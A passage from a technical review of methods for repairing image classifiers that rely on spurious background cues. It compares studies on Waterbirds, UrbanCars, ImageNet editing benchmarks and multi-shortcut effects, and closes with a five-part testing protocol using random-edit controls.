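| Concept-guided fine-tuning | 1,500, plus 30 per class to check concepts | Class only | 50 passes through the 1,500 pictures, plus automatic marking | Not tested |
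| AutoBackSwap | The whole training set | Class, plus object marks on 287 pictures | Full training of the classifier and a small detector | 74.9% → 93.0% |

The two Waterbirds results come from different starting models, so Roder and Schweighofer's own comparison is the fairest. When mismatched pictures were available, retraining the whole ResNet-50 on swapped backgrounds beat training a new final layer by 2.3 points, or about 15 birds. That gain is small given that the model's owner would have to obtain the full training set and repeat the training. Lee and colleagues found no benefit on Waterbirds from tuning every layer instead of one.

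The choice of pictures made a much larger difference. With no mismatched pictures, the gap between the same two methods was 77 points. But an owner could use swapped pictures without full training, by marking the objects in a few hundred pictures, pasting them onto varied backgrounds, and tuning only the final layer or one block on the results. Roder and Schweighofer didn't try this, but DFR worked on ImageNet-9 with pictures of this kind.

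## Testing a repair on new backgrounds, other classes and hard samples

When researchers report that a repair generalises, they may mean any of five results:

1. It works on new images from the same groups, such as waterbirds on land that weren't in the repair data.
2. It works on new kinds of background, such as snow after a repair made with lakes and forests.
3. It works on classes that weren't in the repair data.
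4. It works on natural photographs from another source.
5. It works on hard samples, the images that the unrepaired model gets wrong or barely right.

Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a new final layer fitted on birds over water and land may learn weights $w$ for which

$$w \cdot (h_{\text{water}} - h_{\text{land}}) = 0,$$

so that both backgrounds have the same effect on the score. This puts no limit on $w \cdot (h_{\text{snow}} - h_{\text{land}})$, so snow can still change the answer.

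The categories also overlap. Many images of waterbirds on land are hard samples because the background doesn't match the bird. But if the repair data included other images of waterbirds on land, a good result on the test images shows only that the repair works on new images from a group already in the repair data.

### Which tests the studies ran

In the table, "mixed" means that a test changed several things at once, and a dash means that there seems to be no result.

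| Study or repair | Same groups | New backgrounds | Other classes | Other source | Hard samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, COAR | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and Lu, Evidence Reset | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Santurkar and colleagues, snow-to-road edit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yang and colleagues, repeated rank-one edit | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
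| *Spurious Features Everywhere*, SpuFix | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
| Hakemi and colleagues, single-weight edit | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, location heads | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | – |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, ranked components | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Yeo and colleagues, Locate-Then-Correct | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | – |
| Maliha and Hougen, CIGMA | Yes | – | – | – | – |
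| Holstege and colleagues, JSE | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Joseph and colleagues, sparse features | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, one feature per class | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
| Vitry and colleagues, concepts found from errors | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, surgical fine-tuning | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Yang, Huang and colleagues, hypernetwork edit | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
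| Elisha and colleagues, concept-guided fine-tuning | – | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Thirteen of these 18 repairs have results on Waterbirds. For nine of them, the only evidence about backgrounds comes from new pictures of the same groups, in Waterbirds or in the similar collages of UrbanCars. The training and test pictures in Waterbirds have the same four types of scene. A high worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a repair works on unseen birds from the minority groups of one synthetic dataset, but not whether it works on other backgrounds such as beaches, snow or city streets.

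Waterbirds is still a common test for new methods. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that ViSAE, their toolbox for tracing and editing concepts in vision transformers, improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%.

There is little evidence on how repairs perform on new backgrounds. The main results are DFR's gain on objects pasted onto paintings, the single-weight edit's gain on MetaShift, and the success of rank-one edits with other versions of the same texture. A new version of a texture is a smaller change than a new kind of scene.

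Testing a repair on other classes can reveal harm that doesn't show up on the original class, as it did when Santurkar and colleagues tried fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other classes often fell further when they allowed a larger loss of overall accuracy or added more exemplars.

### Few tests on natural photographs

CounterAnimal is the most direct recent test of whether a localised background repair transfers to natural photographs. Switching off the attention heads that Yeo and colleagues found on Waterbirds barely helped on CounterAnimal, and removing the location heads that Gandelsman and colleagues identified made performance worse.

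These results are discouraging, but they don't show why the repairs failed to transfer. CounterAnimal has different classes, different backgrounds and real photographs instead of collages, and any of these differences could be responsible. For example, the heads that link water to "waterbird" may play little part in linking snow to "polar bear".

Concept-guided fine-tuning did much better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but it updates weights throughout the network, so these results are weak evidence about localised repairs. They are also weak evidence about backgrounds in particular, because neither test changes only the background.

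SpuFix and the method that suppresses one sparse feature per class both improved scores on Spurious ImageNet. Most of the photographs in this benchmark come from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures, so their source differs from ImageNet's. They are also partly hard samples, because other classifiers misclassified them, but none of them shows the class object.

None of the repairs in the table has a known result on Hard ImageNet, which would be a useful test because its objects are small and its background cues are strong. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have tested a localised background repair on natural photographs that include the object.

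### A benchmark for editing vision transformers

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested their hypernetwork edit on a benchmark made entirely of a vision transformer's errors. They collected photographs from Flickr using keywords for ImageNet classes, then classified them with both the ViT-B/16 to be repaired and a stronger ViT-B/16 pretrained with CLIP. They kept the photographs whose two predicted classes were furthest apart in WordNet, and two of the researchers checked the stronger model's labels.

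This gave 2,354 natural photographs in 16 groups. Each group contains one kind of confusion, such as volleyballs that the model calls basketballs. Two more groups contain generated pictures, one with 860 oil paintings from 22 classes and the other with 1,092 pictures of objects under stage lighting from 32 classes.

The researchers edited the model with one picture at a time and measured three things. The success rate is the share of edits that correct the picture used for the edit. The generalisation rate is accuracy on the other pictures in the same group. If $f_{x'}$ is the model after an edit with picture $x'$, and $y$ is the correct label of picture $x$, the rate for group $S$ is

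$$\mathrm{GR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|(|S|-1)} \sum_{x' \in S}\;\sum_{x \in S,\; x \neq x'} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{x'}(x) = y\big].$$

For the 123 volleyball pictures, this means 123 separate edits, each tested on 122 pictures.

The locality rate measures whether an edit leaves unrelated predictions unchanged. Most ImageNet validation pictures are too easy for this test, because even a damaging edit may not change the model's predictions on them. The test therefore uses 2,071 pictures near the model's decision boundary, drawn from ImageNet and two collections of drawings and other renditions.

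Most editing methods corrected the model's prediction for the chosen picture almost every time, but were much less successful at correcting similar errors without changing unrelated predictions. For example, LoRA, which adds low-rank updates to the attention layers, preserved unrelated predictions but corrected few similar errors. ROME also generalised poorly, even though it had worked well on language models.

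The hypernetwork edit had the best combination of generalisation and locality, but improving one still worsened the other. Reducing the share of updated weights from 12.4% to 0.83% preserved more unrelated predictions but corrected fewer similar errors. The owner sets this balance through the mask's threshold.

Huang and colleagues edit attention heads instead. They manage the same trade-off with a learned projection and report better results than earlier methods on both measures.

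#### What the benchmark can reveal about backgrounds

In most of the natural groups, the model mislabels one object as another. The largest group contains 410 pictures of jeeps labelled "half-track". The wrong label is clearly a place in only four groups: umbrellas labelled "restaurant", balloons labelled "toyshop", bananas labelled "grocery store" and fountains labelled "lakeside". These groups contain 354 pictures, or 15% of the natural set. Even these labels may be reasonable, since a photograph can show both a banana and a grocery store.

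A high generalisation rate on the natural groups can also come from a simple shift between two labels. Every picture in the volleyball group has the same correct label, and the model labelled all of them "basketball", so an edit that lowers the "basketball" score on every image could correct the whole group. That edit would also make the model miss real basketballs, but this would barely affect the results on the locality set, which has only about two pictures per ImageNet class. An owner should add pictures of real basketballs to the test.

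The generated groups contain many classes, so an edit is less likely to do well on them just by shifting predictions towards one label. An edit made with an oil painting of a stingray also has to help with paintings of bullfrogs and wine bottles, which tests it on other classes under the same change of style.

Hard samples also depend on the model, so the samples one model gets wrong may not be hard for another. Yang, Huang and colleagues had to filter the benchmark again for the smaller ViT-S/16, and 65% of the natural pictures remained.

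### Why hard samples can be poor repair data

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compared repairing a model with pictures it gets wrong and repairing it with pictures that lack a misleading cue, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

They first extended Singla and Feizi's crowdsourced neuron labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This identified 630 misleading features in 357 classes, such as rippling water for "otter".

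They then ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly these features were present. If $S_c$ is the set of misleading neurons for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on picture $x$, the "spuriosity" of the picture is

$$\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i \in S_c}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low.

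The spurious gap is accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of each class minus accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. The researchers tested 89 models, and all had a gap, usually of 10 to 30 points. The gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and the same classes tended to have large gaps in different models. The researchers infer that a model's training data influences this bias far more than its architecture or training method.

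To reduce the gap, they retrained the final layers of five models in three ways, with 100 training pictures per class each time:

| Pictures used for tuning | Spurious gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest spuriosity | Fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5 | Fell by 1 to 3 points |
| Random | Remained large | Little benefit |
| Misclassified by the original model | Fell slightly more than with random pictures | Fell substantially |

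Some of the improvement with low-spuriosity pictures came from lower accuracy on pictures that contain the cue. This is a drawback for an owner whose users mostly photograph otters in water.

The comparison may also exaggerate the harm from tuning on misclassified pictures. Wang and colleagues stopped tuning once the gap fell below 5 points. If they applied the same rule to every method, the models tuned on misclassified pictures would never have reached that threshold and would have trained for longer. The extra training could explain part of these models' loss of accuracy, but not their failure to close the gap.

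#### Errors have many causes

Wang and colleagues suggest that misclassified pictures make unreliable repair data because many of the errors have causes other than a missing cue, such as a wrong label or several objects in one picture. Pictures without the cue can even be easier. For example, some of their low-spuriosity lighters are easier to see than lighters with a flame in the dark.

Mislabeled pictures can make up much of a repair set even when they are rare in the class. Suppose a class has 1,300 training pictures. The usual background is missing in 5% of them, or 65, and the model gets 40% of these wrong. Another 2% are mislabeled, and the model's correct answers on them count as errors. Each group then produces 26 errors, so half of the repair set is mislabeled.

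Tuning on errors can even strengthen a misleading cue. For the class "car wheel", the cue is the body of a car, but models were on average 54.2 points less accurate when it was present. They tended to predict a type of car, which may also be a correct label. Many of the misclassified images therefore show whole cars labelled "car wheel", and training on them would teach the model to predict "car wheel" whenever a car is present.

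In 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, models did worse when the cue was present. In the five most extreme classes, 80% of the pictures with the strongest cues contained several labelled objects, compared with 8% of those with the weakest cues.

Errors are more useful in Waterbirds because the dataset has two classes and one planted background cue, so many of the errors have the same cause. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared several methods, including Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on pictures that the first one misclassified. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.6% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 34.1% to 26.6% on a harder version of Spawrious, the set of generated dog pictures. The size of that drop is uncertain because each method had only three runs, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

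An owner should choose repair pictures by the cause of the fault, not just by whether the model misclassifies them. A correctly classified picture of an otter on land can be better repair data than a misclassified picture of an otter half hidden behind a log, though the second picture is still useful for testing.

### When the model has more than one shortcut

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, but a model trained on ordinary photographs can learn several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its errors from another.

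One of their examples is a watermark in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, and models learned to associate the text with cartons. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, so the watermark clearly acted as evidence for that class. Some of the overall loss in accuracy may also come from the text covering the objects.

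UrbanCars is a dataset built for controlled tests. The background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of its training pictures. The tests measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. Worst-group accuracy alone would usually reflect only the pictures in which both are unusual.

Many methods reduced one of these gaps but widened another. Li and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet when they retrained only the final layer, so it also affects this type of post-hoc repair.

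#### How removing one cue exposes another

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model. The object and each shortcut add to the correct class's score if they agree with the label. A shortcut that disagrees subtracts from it. If $s$ measures the strength of each cue, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{j\,\text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\,\text{disagrees}} s_j,$$

and the answer is correct when $M > 0$. A repair that removes the background deletes its term from the sum.

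Suppose the object has a strength of 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5.

| Picture | Margin before repair | Margin without the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Before the repair, the model fails only when the background and the watermark both indicate the wrong class. Afterwards, it also fails when only the watermark does, because a correct background no longer outweighs it. The lowest margin still improves, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

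The watermark's strength stays at 1.5 throughout the example, so a repair can increase the errors from another shortcut without making the model rely more on that shortcut. The same would happen after switching off attention heads or projecting out a direction, if the cues' contributions to the score approximately add up.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with both backgrounds and watermarks, training ResNet-50 networks on pictures in which one or both cues were random. Making the background random lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Making the watermark random lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% with both random.

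The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In a test with eight artificial cues on pictures of cats and dogs, removing four of the cues lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points for groups in which only the other four were misleading.

Most of these experiments retrained the whole network. The closest test of a post-hoc repair used a frozen CLIP model with a newly trained final layer, and the average changes all went in the predicted direction. There seems to be no equivalent test for rank-one edits, switched-off attention heads or suppressed features. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset greatly raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but that figure alone doesn't show whether accuracy fell in another group.

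Removing both shortcuts together can work well when the owner knows about them. Retraining only the final layer on Alavi's two-shortcut Waterbirds pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% in a network that had already learned useful features from ImageNet. The same approach reached only 19.0% in a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four strong shortcuts, because that network had not learned enough about the animals. Full retraining reached 71.3%.

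### A protocol for the five tests

An owner should finish choosing the component, layer and strength of an edit before running the final tests. Each test needs its own pictures, separate from those used to make these choices:

1. **Same groups:** Hold back several hundred pictures from each group in the repair data. Report accuracy for every group and the background drop for every class.
2. **New backgrounds:** Hold back whole types of scene. For example, make the repair with lakes and bamboo forests, then test it on oceans, snow and streets. Paste each test object onto several backgrounds and count how often the answer changes.
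3. **Other classes:** Test classes that share the background but weren't in the repair data. Include some that depend on it and some that don't. Santurkar and colleagues found that a VGG16 needed grass to recognise croquet balls but not collies. A good grass repair should therefore help with croquet balls on other surfaces and leave collies alone.
4. **Another source:** Use natural photographs from a different collection, sorted into usual and unusual surroundings. Where possible, match the size and pose of the objects.
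5. **Hard samples:** Use the unrepaired model to select pictures that it gets wrong or barely right. Before the edit, have someone record the likely cause of each difficulty, such as an unusual background, a small object or a doubtful label. Report the results by cause.

The hard set must include both pictures the unrepaired model barely gets wrong and pictures it barely gets right. If the set contained only the model's errors, the unrepaired model would score 0% by definition, and almost any change to the weights would appear to help. Suppose a random edit corrects 20 of 100 errors and spoils 20 of 100 answers that were barely right. Accuracy rises by 20 points on the errors alone but stays the same across all 200 pictures.

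#### Random edits as a control

Every test should also include random edits of the same kind and size as the repair, as Gandelsman and colleagues did when they ablated random attention heads. For a rank-one edit, this means adding a random rank-one matrix of the same size to the same layer. For final-layer retraining, it means retraining on the same number of randomly chosen pictures.

One random edit isn't enough for comparison, because results can vary widely from one random edit to another. If the real edit were no better than 19 random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all on a test. The owner should compare the edits on accuracy and on changes in scores across exemplar pairs.

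Similar controls are feasible outside Waterbirds. *V-SEAM* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, compared removing ten selected attention heads with removing ten random ones. It also tested a gentler edit, rescaling selected heads, on two datasets from other sources. It did not test a background repair, but few of the background repairs in the table combine a random comparison with a test on data from other sources.

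#### Checking for side effects

The model's owner should count corrected answers and new errors separately, on both ordinary pictures and pictures near the decision boundary. The test should include classes for which the background is legitimate evidence. For example, a repair that suppresses water should be tested on the class "lakeside".

The test should also include at least one other likely shortcut, such as a watermark or an object that often appears nearby. The model's owner needs four sets of pictures: one where both cues agree with the label, one where only the background misleads, one where only the other cue misleads, and one where both mislead. If accuracy on the third set falls after a background repair, the correct background may have been offsetting the misleading cue.

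The exemplar pairs also need checking. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird in some edited training pictures while keeping the old label. When only the background cue was random, making 5% of the edits faulty in this way reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Finding no mistakes in 50 checked pairs doesn't rule out a 5% fault rate, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is still 5.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checked pairs without a mistake.

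The pattern of failures can guide the next attempt. If a repair works on lakes but not on oceans, the model's owner probably needs more varied backgrounds in the repair data. If it works on new collages but not on natural photographs, the edit may depend on pasted edges or unusually clear objects. If it corrects only the hard samples with unusual backgrounds, it may be working as intended, and the remaining errors need a different repair.
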